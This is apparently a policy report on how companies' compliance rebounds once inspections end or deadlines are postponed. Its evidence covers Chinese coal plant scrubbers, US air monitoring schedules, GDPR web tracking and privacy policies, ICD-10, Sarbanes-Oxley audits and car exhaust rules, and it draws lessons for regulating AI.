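The plants had achieved the drop through measures that were easy to undo. About 80% of them already owned a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. By one estimate, the labour and energy needed to run one cost a quarter of a generator's profit margin, so many plants apparently left theirs off or ran them only part of the time. Plants also cut electricity output by 3 to 7%, far too little to explain the fall in pollution. Karplus and Wu infer that the rest came from switching the scrubbers on. They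 estimated output from nitrogen oxides, another exhaust gas, which rises and falls with the amount of coal burnt. For nearly six months after the inspection, output was 3 to 6% above its earlier level, perhaps because plants were catching up on annual production targets.

An earlier draft of the study, Karplus and Wu (2019), considers three reasons the plants might not have cut pollution before. Managers might not have known that pollution mattered, might not have known how to reduce it, or might have lacked an incentive to do so. If the problem had been know-how, pollution would have stayed low once managers had learned. It rose again, which suggests that they lacked an incentive, as deterrence theory would predict.

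#### Plants that outranked the city

All types of plant cut pollution by similar amounts during the inspections, but state-owned plants answering to provincial or national authorities went back to polluting sooner than those answering to the city. After the central team left, the city's environmental bureau was in charge again, and it has little power over companies owned by higher levels of government. Managers at these plants could be fairly sure that nobody would punish them, while managers at city-owned plants had to wait to find out whether the local bureau had become stricter.

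Among the plants that outranked the city, those with scrubbers rebounded fastest. Sulphur dioxide is invisible, so an official can't easily tell from outside that a plant has switched off its scrubber. Larger plants rebounded more, but size alone could not explain the difference between centrally and locally controlled plants.

Automatic monitors sent air quality data to the central government's environment ministry throughout, and the rebound in pollution shows up in those data. The ministry had the information when the plants went back to polluting but didn't act on it, at least not quickly. Better monitoring alone may therefore not be enough.

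Inspectors came back about two years later. Wu (2023), in *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, found that the second round had a weaker effect because plants had learned how seriously to take the campaign. The improvement may have lasted longer at plants that outranked their city government and received direct attention from the central government.

Other studies of the same inspections reached different results. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China*, found that cities kept their lower levels of sulphur dioxide and coarse particles after the first round. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality* (2019) found no significant effect on sulphur dioxide at all. City air also contains pollution from factories, home heating and traffic, so neither result contradicts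 the rebound near the power plants. Karplus and Wu's readings were taken closer to the source, so they are better evidence of how particular companies behaved. Because the results differ so much, it is more certain that pollution rebounded than by how much.

Stricter emission limits seem to have worked better than inspections. Karplus and Wu attribute the gradual fall in sulphur dioxide between 2015 and 2018 to stricter national limits, and found no sign that the inspections contributed to it. But Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, found that although the plants' own readings fell sharply after a tougher limit, satellite measurements matched those readings less closely where the limit had tightened most, so some plants may have overstated their cuts.

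Slusarewicz and Karplus (2025), in *Changes in the Temporal Targeting of the U.S. National Ambient Air Quality*, found that U.S. coal plants cut sulphur dioxide emissions during their peak hours by about a third after the authorities classified their county under a 2010 standard. Unlike a month-long visit, that classification stays in place after officials leave.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

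When checks are predictable, the rebound happens on a much shorter cycle. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine-particle pollution below a national limit. Counties that fail face stricter rules for their factories and can lose highway funding. To save money, many monitoring sites measure the air only once every six days, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance.

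*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on days when the monitors were on and days when they were off. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a small gap, about the same as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's reading for the previous month had been above the level of the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been good.

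Few things other than the monitoring schedule repeat every six days, so it is hard to explain the gap any other way. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors for pollutants that have no legal limit. When a six-day monitor closed for good, the gap disappeared, because pollution rose on the days it used to measure and hardly changed on the others. So someone had been holding pollution down on monitored days without moving it to other days.

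Individual factories are unlikely to have done this on their own, since they rarely see last month's readings and would have to coordinate. Local governments have the information and the motive. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, asking people to drive less and save energy, on a day when the monitors were running. The effect accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in his data, so the warnings can't be the full explanation.

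More frequent checks might help. At sites that measured every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. However, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine particles were on average 9% higher when some of the every-third-day sites were offline, and 4% higher when some of the daily sites were. Daily sites have no scheduled off-days, but the local agencies that run them can choose when to switch them off.

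The Inspector General stressed that the figures do not prove bad intent at any particular site. But among the sites with worse air when offline, 18% would have gone from meeting the limit to breaking it if the offline period had counted. The EPA agreed to stop publishing the schedule widely and to use other measurements to screen for suspicious gaps. OSHA's unannounced visits never had this weakness, which may be one reason their effects seem to last longer.

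### Promises without a regulator behind them

Good evidence on whether an industry can police itself after inspectors leave is hard to get. OSHA runs a voluntary programme for companies with strong safety practices, and its members have injury rates far below their industry's average. But as Levine pointed out to Congress, companies need a below-average injury rate to join and stay in, so the low rates alone don't show that the programme reduces injuries.

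Looking at trends in members' injury rates doesn't solve the problem. Levine gave the example of 100 companies with average injury rates that all adopt the programme's methods in order to join. Even if the methods do nothing, some companies will have fewer injuries after two years by luck, and only those can become members. The members will appear to have improved dramatically since they adopted the methods. A fair test would have to include the companies that tried and failed to qualify.

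The best-known test of industry self-regulation concerns Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a few years after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India. Members promised to follow common codes on safety and pollution, and faced no real penalty if they didn't. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

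Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act that had committed to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records, which regulators would most like to reform, were less likely to follow through.

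Both results come from comparing companies that chose to make a promise with companies that didn't, so they are weaker evidence than a lottery would provide. But like the Chinese findings, they indicate that companies behave better under a regulator they expect to stay.

### What makes a change last

The usual explanation is that companies keep the investments they have made but reverse changes to how they operate. A company gains nothing by taking down a guardrail, but if it has slowed production, it will speed up again as soon as it can. The workplace studies support this only indirectly, because they count injuries and don't record what each company changed.

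The Chinese scrubbers complicate the explanation. Most plants had already made the large investment in scrubbers before the inspectors came, and it still didn't keep the air clean. Running costs and the chance of getting caught mattered more than the purchase. The pre-emption model described earlier treats cleaner equipment as a commitment that companies can't reverse, but that holds only if the equipment is cheap to run or difficult to switch off.

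Repeat visits help if companies expect the next one to matter. When China's first round of inspections began, it wasn't clear there would be a second, so plants could treat it as a one-off. The weaker effect of the later round suggests that repeat visits aren't enough if plants face few consequences for lapsing between them. Surprise also matters, since the counties Zou studied had a check every six days for years and adjusted to the schedule.

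Some of the measures that companies take when they use or build AI stay in place once made, like guardrails, while others cost money to keep running, like scrubbers. Once a company has removed a misleading variable from its hiring software, it has little reason to put it back. Having a person review each rejected application costs money every day, and a manager can stop it without anyone outside noticing. A postponed deadline would therefore probably do more damage to human review than to the design of the software, although none of these studies tested that.

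### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

All of the studies rely on measurements that the company didn't fully control. Injured workers know that they are injured and can file a claim. Monitors and satellites measure pollution whether or not a plant cooperates. A job applicant whom software has ranked too low usually never finds out, and someone has to compare thousands of decisions to show discrimination. For the severe risks that frontier developers test for, such as help with building weapons, the hope is that there will never be any harm to count. A researcher could not detect a 9% fall in either kind of harm with today's data.

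AI incident reports could mislead as the injury logs did. A good inspector would push frontier developers to report more of the incidents SB 53 covers, so the count would rise while conduct improved.

Another limit is that only a few companies train the most capable models, so random inspection would tell researchers little about them. OSHA could hold a lottery among thousands of workplaces, and Karplus and Wu studied 973 plants. Random inspection could work for the many employers, banks and hospitals that use high-risk systems, if an authority were willing to do it.

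The companies also hold most of the information. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, note that regulators often rely on organisations to monitor their own compliance, which can give those organisations a reason to choose when to monitor. AI developers run most of their own safety tests and decide which to publish, and there is no equivalent of satellite pollution data to check what they leave out.

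AI is easier to check than a power plant in one respect, because software can record every test, with the date and model version, and an inspector can ask for the record months later. The record would show whether a company kept testing during a delay, which is roughly what Karplus and Wu had to infer about the scrubbers. It would be much weaker evidence of whether the tests were any good.

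## What happened to compliance after the GDPR took effect?

The closest precedent for the EU AI Act is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations collect, share and use personal data. Like the Act, it regulates a fast-changing technology, bases its fines on worldwide revenue and had a widely known start date. Legislators passed it in April 2016 and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to prepare. It binds foreign companies that target people in the EU, and its maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

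National authorities enforce the law, and in a 2020 survey 21 of 30 said they lacked the resources to do so. The law's maximum fine is high, and France's privacy regulator, CNIL, fined Google €50 million in January 2019. But regulators issued no fines over websites' use of cookies, the small files that identify a visitor's browser, until December 2020, two and a half years after the law took effect.

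### Websites before and after the deadline

Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or add social media buttons. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts each vendor's servers and often sends an identifier that the GDPR treats as personal data. Researchers can record these contacts from outside, so they don't have to ask websites whether they comply.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, counted the vendors that 27,303 popular websites loaded without visitors' permission. (Garrett Johnson is a different economist from the Johnson who studied OSHA's press releases.) They started with the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the US, Canada and the world. Their software opened each home page 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, through a connection that made the visitor appear to be in France, and never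 clicked on a consent button.

The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of 15%. Three quarters of that fall came between the scans of 23–24 May and 25–28 May, and separate data on 1,322 of the sites show almost no change in March and April. Companies had two years to comply, but most acted in the last few days. Deterrence theory predicts this delay for a measure that takes little preparation.

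By December the average number of vendors per site was back to its level before the deadline. Advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, were the main exception. Sites had cut them by 24% in the first week and still used 6% fewer at the end of the year, a difference of about 0.3 vendors per site. The journal version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), also stresses that this reduction persisted.

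Most of the later growth in vendor use came from vendors that the site hadn't used before the deadline. Only about a third of the links that sites cut in the first week had returned by December, so a temporary pause while sites worked out how to use vendors lawfully explains only part of the growth. Cookies from outside vendors also became more common again for visitors who had never given consent, a practice that the Irish and Dutch regulators consider a breach. The spread of tools for requesting consent explains less than 2% of the rebound.

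The cuts also favoured the largest vendors. Among sites that dropped either Google's advertising platform or a competitor's, 98.9% kept Google's. Some of the early compliance therefore left one company with a larger share of the remaining data.

### The chance of a fine as a tax

An earlier draft, *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020), models why sites might cut vendors and then add them again. A site earns revenue R and pays its vendors. If it believes it has a chance α of receiving the maximum fine, its expected fine is 0.04 × α × R, which is a fixed percentage of revenue, like a tax.

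Suppose a vendor raises a news site's yearly revenue by €10,000 and charges €9,950. If the site sees a 25% chance of a fine, it expects to lose 1% of its revenue. That reduces the vendor's contribution to €9,900, which is less than its fee, so the site drops it. If the perceived chance later falls to 10%, even though the law hasn't changed, the expected loss falls to 0.4%. The vendor's contribution is then €9,960, so the site hires it again.

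The model predicts a fall, but one that is too small. Even if a fine were certain, it would amount to a tax of only 4%. For an advertising-funded site with 14 or 15 vendors, the model's formula then gives a fall of 2% to 4%, far less than the observed 15%. The model also assumes that the chance of a fine is the same however many vendors a site uses, so a site can't lower that chance by cutting vendors. Managers probably thought they could, and they may also have feared bad press and legal costs. The 2022 version of the paper omits the model.

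Sites with few European visitors provide better evidence that the penalty mattered, because they earn little in the EU but risk a fine based on their worldwide revenue. Three months after the deadline, sites with up to 10% of their audience in the EU used 2.8 fewer vendors for a French visitor than before, while sites with mostly European audiences used about 0.5 fewer.

Sites may have added vendors back because they stopped expecting fines. In their 2020 draft, Johnson and colleagues examined this using a 2008 survey that asked 4,835 people responsible for personal data in companies how strict their national regulator was. Respondents rated the regulators in Germany and Sweden strictest and those in Bulgaria and Greece least strict. The researchers then gave each site a strictness score based on where its visitors lived. Sites under the least strict regulators were back to their earlier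 number of vendors by July 2018, while those under the strictest took until the end of the year.

Sites under stricter regulators brought vendors back more slowly, as one would expect if sites under lax regulators concluded sooner that no fine was coming, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the draft's statistical model, a regulator one standard deviation stricter slowed the return by about 0.1 vendors over half a year, out of a total rebound of about two. Sites under strict regulators had also cut slightly fewer vendors to begin with, so they had fewer to restore. The survey used to measure strictness was ten years old. In the 2022 version, which also accounts for Google searches for the GDPR, strictness by itself no longer has a statistically significant link with the speed of the return, and Johnson and colleagues call the strictness measure a flawed proxy.

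Searches for the GDPR peaked around the deadline and fell quickly over the summer. Sites used more vendors at times and in places where people searched less. News coverage drives such searches, so the pattern could mean that managers had stopped fearing a fine or that they had stopped thinking about the law.

### How much of the rebound was ordinary growth?

Websites had been adding vendors since the 1990s, and the number they used grew by 6% in the year before the deadline. At that rate, the average site would have used about 15 vendors by December 2018, so the law may still have been holding the number down by about 3%. Johnson and colleagues estimate that ordinary growth could account for about a fifth of the rebound. They trust the first-week figure most because later figures also reflect other changes that year.

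*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) compares EU publishers with publishers outside the law's reach, 294 in all, from May 2017 to December 2019. The number of trackers, which are vendors' tools for following people online, rose in both groups, but less among the EU publishers. They ended up with about four fewer trackers each, or 15% fewer, than the comparison implied they would have had without the law. The law mostly reduced trackers that collect and share personal data, and had only a limited effect on advertising trackers.

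Johnson and colleagues doubt that a clean control group exists, because sites outside the EU also have European visitors and may have changed their practices for everyone. Their data still support a lasting effect. Three months after the deadline, the same sites loaded 1.4 more vendors for a visitor who appeared to be in the US than for one in France.

The two studies disagree about advertising, where Johnson and colleagues found some of the most persistent cuts and Miller and colleagues found little reduction. The studies collected their data in different ways, and one covered only 294 publishers. Most of the sudden drop in May 2018 reversed within months, but EU sites probably still used fewer trackers than they would have without the law.

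### When a regulator started fining

CNIL published its final rules on cookies on 1 October 2020 and gave websites until 1 April 2021 to comply. In December 2020 it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. Between 2020 and July 2021 it issued about 70 formal notices or sanctions over cookies, most to sites it did not name.

Johnson and colleagues scanned websites again from January 2020 to June 2021, still as a French visitor. In the four weeks around CNIL's deadline, the average number of vendors fell 3.6% from 12.3. The drop was about a fifth as large as in 2018, but sites had already been cutting vendors for a year. It seems to have lasted longer than the 2018 drop, more than half of which was reversed within 11 weeks. In 2021, market concentration, which moves opposite to vendor use in these data, stayed fairly level for about two months after the deadline, so there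 was no sign of a quick rebound in vendor use.

Vendor use fell by an even larger 7% between August and October 2020, when the advertising industry's European association replaced its system for passing visitors' consent choices to vendors. This fits the attention view, since sites had to review their vendors one by one to adopt the new version. Vendor use had also declined in early 2020, before either event, so the regulator can't account for the whole fall.

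The scans ended before CNIL fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million in January 2022. *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, reports that persistent tracking has decreased in the EU, while US sites still use far more trackers. It also notes that the tracking industry's structure is largely the same, with fewer and larger companies dominating it. Comparing the EU with the US can't isolate the effect of fines, because US law mostly lets sites track people until they opt out.

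*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that after Google's first fine, in 2019, European visitors' traffic to websites fell by a further 5.1% relative to other visitors' traffic. This is weak evidence about how websites behaved, because traffic measures how much people used them, and the fall may have had another cause.

The most plausible reading of the website data is that operators' belief in enforcement was strongest around May 2018, weakened when no fines followed, and recovered when a regulator set a new date and began to penalize violations. But nobody asked the operators what they believed, and both recoveries in compliance coincided with other changes in the industry.

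### The part that inspectors can check

The GDPR also requires companies to explain what they do with personal data, usually in a privacy policy. The law lists the items a policy must contain, so an inspector can check for each one. It also requires "clear and plain language", which is a matter of judgement. An EU advisory body suggested readability tests but didn't name one, and the EU's highest court has not said how to assess the requirement, according to *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2026).

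*Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) models the two duties as a game between a company and an inspector. Suppose a policy is worth €100 to the company, or nothing if the inspector finds a breach. Meeting each duty costs €40. An inspector who checks both duties notices missing items 90% of the time and unclear writing 60% of the time.

A company that meets both duties keeps €20. If it lists the items but writes unclearly, it has a 40% chance of keeping €60, worth €24 on average, so it chooses to write unclearly. Writing clearly but leaving out the items would be worth only €6. If the inspector caught unclear writing 70% of the time instead of 60%, writing unclearly would be worth €18 and the company would meet both duties. An authority that can check only one duty per policy has to choose unpredictably, because companies would ignore a duty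 that it never checked.

Ganglmair and colleagues studied 585,329 privacy policies from the Internet Archive, which 75,683 German companies had posted between 2014 and mid-2021. Policies did not change noticeably when legislators passed the GDPR in 2016. In the quarter when it took effect, the number of topics they covered jumped by about 63%, and the amount of required information they gave jumped by about 118%. Ganglmair and colleagues report these increases as about 50% and 80%, but those figures are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases.

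Of two readability scores based on word and sentence length, one showed policies becoming 4% harder to read and the other showed them becoming 0.4% easier, so on average the law did little for readability.

Closer scrutiny seems to have limited the decline in readability. Ganglmair and colleagues assumed that German regulators would watch the same industries that the UK's privacy regulator had pursued before 2018. On the first score, readability fell by 3.2% in the industries with the most UK cases per company and by 4.5% in those with none. However, it fell by 4.8% in industries with a medium number, so the decline did not shrink steadily as scrutiny increased.

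Regulators' budgets made an even smaller difference. Each German state funds its own data protection authority, and in 2018 the budgets ranged from roughly €5 to more than €40 per company. Where budgets were €30 per company higher, readability declined by about half a percentage point less. That result is statistically weak, and there was no clear effect on the second score.

Another possibility is that companies neglected readability because clear writing is expensive. Ganglmair and colleagues reply that the cost of clear writing shouldn't depend on a regulator's budget or on which industries the regulator has pursued. Their argument is convincing for budgets, since the law is the same in every state, but less so for industries, because some use data in ways that are harder to explain.

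The changes to privacy policies also lasted better than the cuts in vendors. The amount of required information in the policies kept growing after 2018, while websites' use of vendors went back up. Running costs probably explain the difference, as they did with the Chinese scrubbers, because a site that gives up advertising cookies keeps losing revenue. Research that Johnson and colleagues cite found that advertising prices fall by about half without these cookies.

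Some duties in the AI Act are easier to check than others. An inspector can easily see whether a company has the required technical documentation, but judging whether the company has done enough to support its staff's AI literacy is much harder. The evidence from the GDPR suggests that companies will complete the documents first, and that the documents will reveal little about whether they have met the duties that are harder to check.

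Authorities can make a vague duty easier to check by setting a minimum score. Several US states require insurance contracts to reach a certain readability score, such as 40 in Texas and 50 in Michigan. Companies can then aim at the score itself, for example by splitting long sentences, and a readable policy can still be untrue.

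## What did companies do when earlier regulatory deadlines were postponed?

The GDPR took effect on the date legislators had announced, and websites returned to their earlier practices only when no fines followed. Governments have also postponed deadlines, sometimes weeks before companies had to comply. Four postponements are documented well enough to compare: new medical codes in the US, an audit rule for small American companies, the first strict limits on car exhaust, and the EU's sustainability reports. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and simple counts, which show what companies did during a delay but rarely what they would have done without one.

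### Medical codes

American doctors and hospitals put a diagnosis code on every claim they send to an insurer. The government had ordered them to move from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases to the tenth, ICD-10, which describes illnesses in more detail. The switch had already been postponed once and was due on 1 October 2014, but that spring Congress put it off again, and the new date became 1 October 2015.

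The Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI), an industry body, had surveyed ICD-10 preparations since 2009. Health Data Management's *Survey Shows Providers Making Little ICD-10 Progress* gives the results from August 2014, a few months after the delay. The 514 respondents included 324 providers (doctors and hospitals), two thirds of whom had slowed their work or put it on hold. The share of providers that had finished an impact assessment (a review of which systems the new codes would affect) was about half, unchanged since October 2013. About 35% had begun testing with outside partners. In October 2013, some 60% had expected to reach that stage by the middle of 2014, so many were probably behind schedule before Congress acted.

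Health plans and software vendors kept preparing after the postponement. More than half of the plans had begun external testing, up from less than a quarter, and the share of vendors with a product ready had nearly doubled to about two thirds. Vendors had a reason to finish early because they could sell a finished product to many customers, while for a small medical practice the new codes were only an expense.

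WEDI repeated its survey in February 2015, and Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine, reported that the share of providers that had begun external testing had dropped to 25%. Most of the drop must have come from a change in who answered, though WEDI took it to mean that providers were falling further behind. Providers that had begun testing could leave that category only by finishing, and only a few had done so. The second survey included 796 providers, more than twice as many as the first.

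*Providers Falling Behind on ICD-10 Readiness* (2015), published in the managed care journal AJMC, reported that three fifths of hospitals and health systems had finished their impact assessments, compared with less than a fifth of physician practices. This gap suggests how much a survey's results depend on its mix of respondents. If the true shares were 60% and 20%, a sample made up of three quarters hospitals would show 50% finished and an even split would show 40%, although nobody had done any less work. The surveys are good evidence that many providers stopped, since two thirds said so directly, but poor evidence that providers went backwards.

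The reasons providers gave fit two of the explanations set out earlier. More than half of the responses in each group mentioned uncertainty about further delays, as deterrence theory would predict for a company that sees some chance of never having to comply. An even larger share, three fifths, mentioned competing internal priorities, as the attention view would predict. More than a third of providers didn't know when they would begin external testing, although the switch was only eight months away. These providers were presumably not waiting for the right moment to restart, since they would then have had a date in mind.

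WEDI warned of "significant disruption" when the switch to ICD-10 took effect on 1 October 2015. *ICD-10 Transition Moves Forward*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reports no such disruption in the federal insurance programme for older people over the first 27 days. Providers submitted 4.6 million claims a day, the usual number. Medicare rejected 2.0% of them as incomplete or invalid, the same as before, and denied 10.1% of the claims it processed, against a baseline of 10%. Invalid ICD-10 codes accounted for 0.09% of claims, about 4,000 a day. CMS had expected 0.17%, but it had never collected this data before and based that estimate on tests earlier in 2015.

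These figures leave out private insurers and don't show whether paid claims had the right diagnosis. Medicare had also made the first year easier by promising in July 2015 not to deny doctors' claims just because a code was too general, as long as it came from the right family. Still, a large failure to prepare would have appeared in the rejections, and it didn't.

The lost months may have done no harm because providers caught up over the summer. Or vendors and insurers, which had never stopped preparing, may have done most of the important work, so that a small practice needed little more than an update to its billing software. Either way, a survey of preparations eight months before the deadline poorly predicted what happened on the day. The delay also burdened providers that had prepared early. A hospital that had trained its coders for October 2014 had to keep them in practice for another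 year on codes they could not yet use.

### Auditors for small companies

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. Companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands had to comply from late 2004.

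Smaller companies were supposed to follow in 2005. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, repeatedly postponed the auditor's check for them. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the October 2009 extension was the sixth. Managers of these companies had to assess their own controls from December 2007, but the SEC reduced the pressure by exempting the assessments from one of the provisions that let investors sue over misleading filings.

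The last extension shows how one delay can lead to another. In 2008 the SEC had postponed the check by a year, partly so that its staff could study the costs. The staff published their study on 2 October 2009, less than three months before the new date. In *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2009), the SEC explained that it was giving small companies another six months because many might not have prepared while they waited for the study.

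The SEC said it did not expect to defer the duty again, and its chair, Mary Schapiro, promised "no further Commission extensions", according to the Journal of Accountancy. On 8 October 2009, within a week of the announcement, a member of Congress introduced a bill to block the requirement, according to a note by the law firm Cooley, *SEC extends SOX 404(b) compliance date—again—for non-accelerated filers*. The SEC granted no more extensions, but on 21 July 2010, five weeks after the final date, the Dodd-Frank Act exempted these companies. About 5,500 companies, 61% of all US public companies, never had to comply.

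#### Who complied anyway

*Internal Controls* (2013), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted the small companies that hired an auditor for the check even though they didn't have to.

| Year | Small companies with a voluntary check | All small companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 80 | 6,333 | 1.3% |
| 2006 | 103 | 5,858 | 1.8% |
| 2007 | 160 | 5,530 | 2.9% |
| 2008 | 256 | 5,915 | 4.3% |
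| 2009 | 435 | 6,285 | 6.9% |
| 2010 | 350 | 6,166 | 5.7% |
| 2011 | 299 | 5,459 | 5.5% |

The GAO thinks some companies complied because they expected the SEC to enforce the rule soon. The rise up to 2009 and the fall after the exemption are consistent with this, but the stock market may explain part of both. Share prices collapsed in 2008, and in 2009 the number of companies above the $75 million threshold fell by 469 while the number below it rose by 370. Companies that dropped below the threshold already had auditors checking their controls. If they kept those audits, they would have counted as complying voluntarily without having prepared for a deadline.

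Even in the peak year, more than 93% of small companies did no more than was required. After the exemption, the number of volunteers fell by almost a third in two years, though it stayed well above its 2005 level. The totals don't show whether the same companies continued.

In its 2020 assessment of the exemption, the SEC cites a study of companies that had admitted a serious weakness in their controls in 2008. A year later, 49 of the 160 small companies (31%), which were exempt from auditor checks, reported no such weakness, compared with 64 of the 83 larger companies (77%), whose auditors had to check. Larger companies have more money for repairs, so auditor checks don't explain the whole gap. On the other hand, some of the 49 may have stopped reporting a weakness they still had.

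#### Was the exemption worth it?

In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They also estimated its costs at companies that left bad controls in place: $719 million in weaker operating performance, and $935 million in declines in market value that were delayed because the companies hadn't disclosed those controls.

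Nobody can directly observe which companies wrongly reported their controls as effective, so Ge and colleagues estimated how many did by using traits, such as youth and losses, of companies with known weaknesses. They concluded that 9.3% of small companies reporting effective controls did not have them. They then looked at companies that grew past the threshold and came under the auditor's check, and inferred that the check would have corrected 38.1% of the false reports and missed the rest. That would have lowered the misreporting rate by about 3.5 percentage points to 5.8%, the figure that Free Writings (2018), a securities law blog, gives in its summary of a sample of 5,302 companies.

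The two costs minus the savings come to more than $1.2 billion, but that isn't a valid estimate of the total loss, because the $935 million reflects a delayed fall in share prices that would have happened anyway. If a share worth $8 trades at $10 until investors learn of the weakness, anyone who sells it before then gains the $2 that the buyer loses. This is unfair to the buyer and may send money to the wrong companies, but the $2 isn't lost wealth.

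The remaining comparison is between an estimated loss of $719 million and savings of $388 million, and the savings figure is probably too low. It covers only auditors' fees, but companies also spend staff time and money on software. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites a 2013 survey in which auditors' fees made up almost half of the total cost of Section 404. If the exemption had also spared small companies the other half, the savings would have been close to $800 million, more than the estimated loss. But managers still had to assess the controls, so the exemption can't have removed all of the other costs. The true savings lie somewhere between the two figures, so it is uncertain whether they exceeded the loss.

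The $719 million estimate also has a weakness, because it depends on the assumption that companies hiding bad controls would have gained as much from repairing them as companies that disclosed and repaired theirs. The SEC doubts that such results for one group apply to the other. Companies that disclose a fault may already have better managers.

The total cost is less clear than who bore it. Shareholders of every exempt company saved on fees, while shareholders of the small fraction that misreported suffered the losses.

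Most of the research that the SEC reviewed in 2020 links auditors' checks to more reliable financial statements. But two studies of smaller companies, with data from 2007 onwards, found no such link, and one of them found lower reliability at companies with the check. The SEC suspects that auditors did this work less well for a time after 2007, when a new standard reduced what they had to do.

#### The exemption grew

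In 2012 Congress exempted newly listed "emerging growth companies" from the auditor's check of internal controls for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue, many of them biotechnology firms with no product to sell yet. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, compared companies just under the new revenue line with companies just over it, and found no decline in the quality of controls or accounts among those newly exempt. This is a stronger design than comparing all small companies with all large ones. But the newly exempt companies had been through the auditor's check before, so they may have been relying on controls they had already built, which most of the companies that Ge and colleagues studied had never done.

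Some companies also took steps to stay exempt. According to research the SEC reviewed, companies near the $75 million threshold were more likely to release bad news in the quarter when the SEC measured their size, to pay more to shareholders and to invest less. A size threshold can therefore change corporate behavior in ways unrelated to the rule itself.

Companies that moved early paid more in fees than they would have later. An SEC survey found that the average cost of the check fell from about $821,000 to $584,000 after regulators simplified it in 2007. That average covers companies of all sizes, so a small one would have paid less in both periods. Investors seem to have valued the spending. *To exempt or not to exempt non-accelerated filers* found that small companies' share prices fell on 4 November 2009, when the exemption was announced as permanent, and that most of the loss fell on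 companies that had not complied voluntarily.

### Car exhaust

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. Carmakers could be fined up to $10,000 for each car that didn't comply. No carmaker had the technology in production. Legislators knew this and meant the deadline to force the industry to develop it.

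The Environmental Protection Agency could grant one extra year. Its head, William Ruckelshaus, refused in 1972 but granted it in April 1973, after a federal appeals court told him to reconsider. Congress added more time in 1974, during the oil crisis. In 1975 the agency allowed another year because it feared that the new exhaust equipment would give off sulphuric acid. By the summer of 1977 carmakers were about to build 1978 models that would break the law, and Congress postponed the deadlines again. Cars had to meet the hydrocarbon limit in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, five and six years late. Congress also loosened the nitrogen oxides limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0. A 1990 law restored the stricter limit, starting with the 1994 models.

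Carmakers still adopted the technology, in two steps. Most new American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, which turns carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into less harmful gases. Most 1981 models had a three-way converter, which also treats nitrogen oxides. Each step coincided with a limit taking effect. When Ruckelshaus granted the first extension, he set interim limits for 1975 that most cars could meet only with a converter, and tougher ones for California. The extension therefore weakened the requirements, but carmakers still had to meet some limit every year.

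Between 1975 and 1979, US limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from cars stayed the same, and carmakers had no reason to sell anything cleaner than the limits required. But a new exhaust system takes years to develop, so sales in those years are weak evidence of what carmakers' laboratories were doing. Work on the three-way converter clearly continued during the delays, because Volvo was selling cars with one in California from the 1977 model year. California's stricter limits probably helped by giving companies a market where the pressure had not eased.

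Companies that complied early did not obviously suffer. In late 1972 Honda showed the EPA an engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, while the large American carmakers were arguing that nobody could meet them on time. Honda began selling the engine in the US in 1975. Its success also weakened the case for delay, although Honda made small cars, and heavy American cars were harder to clean up. Officials already had some reason to be suspicious of the industry, because in 1969 the Justice Department had sued the large carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting this.

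### Sustainability reports in the EU

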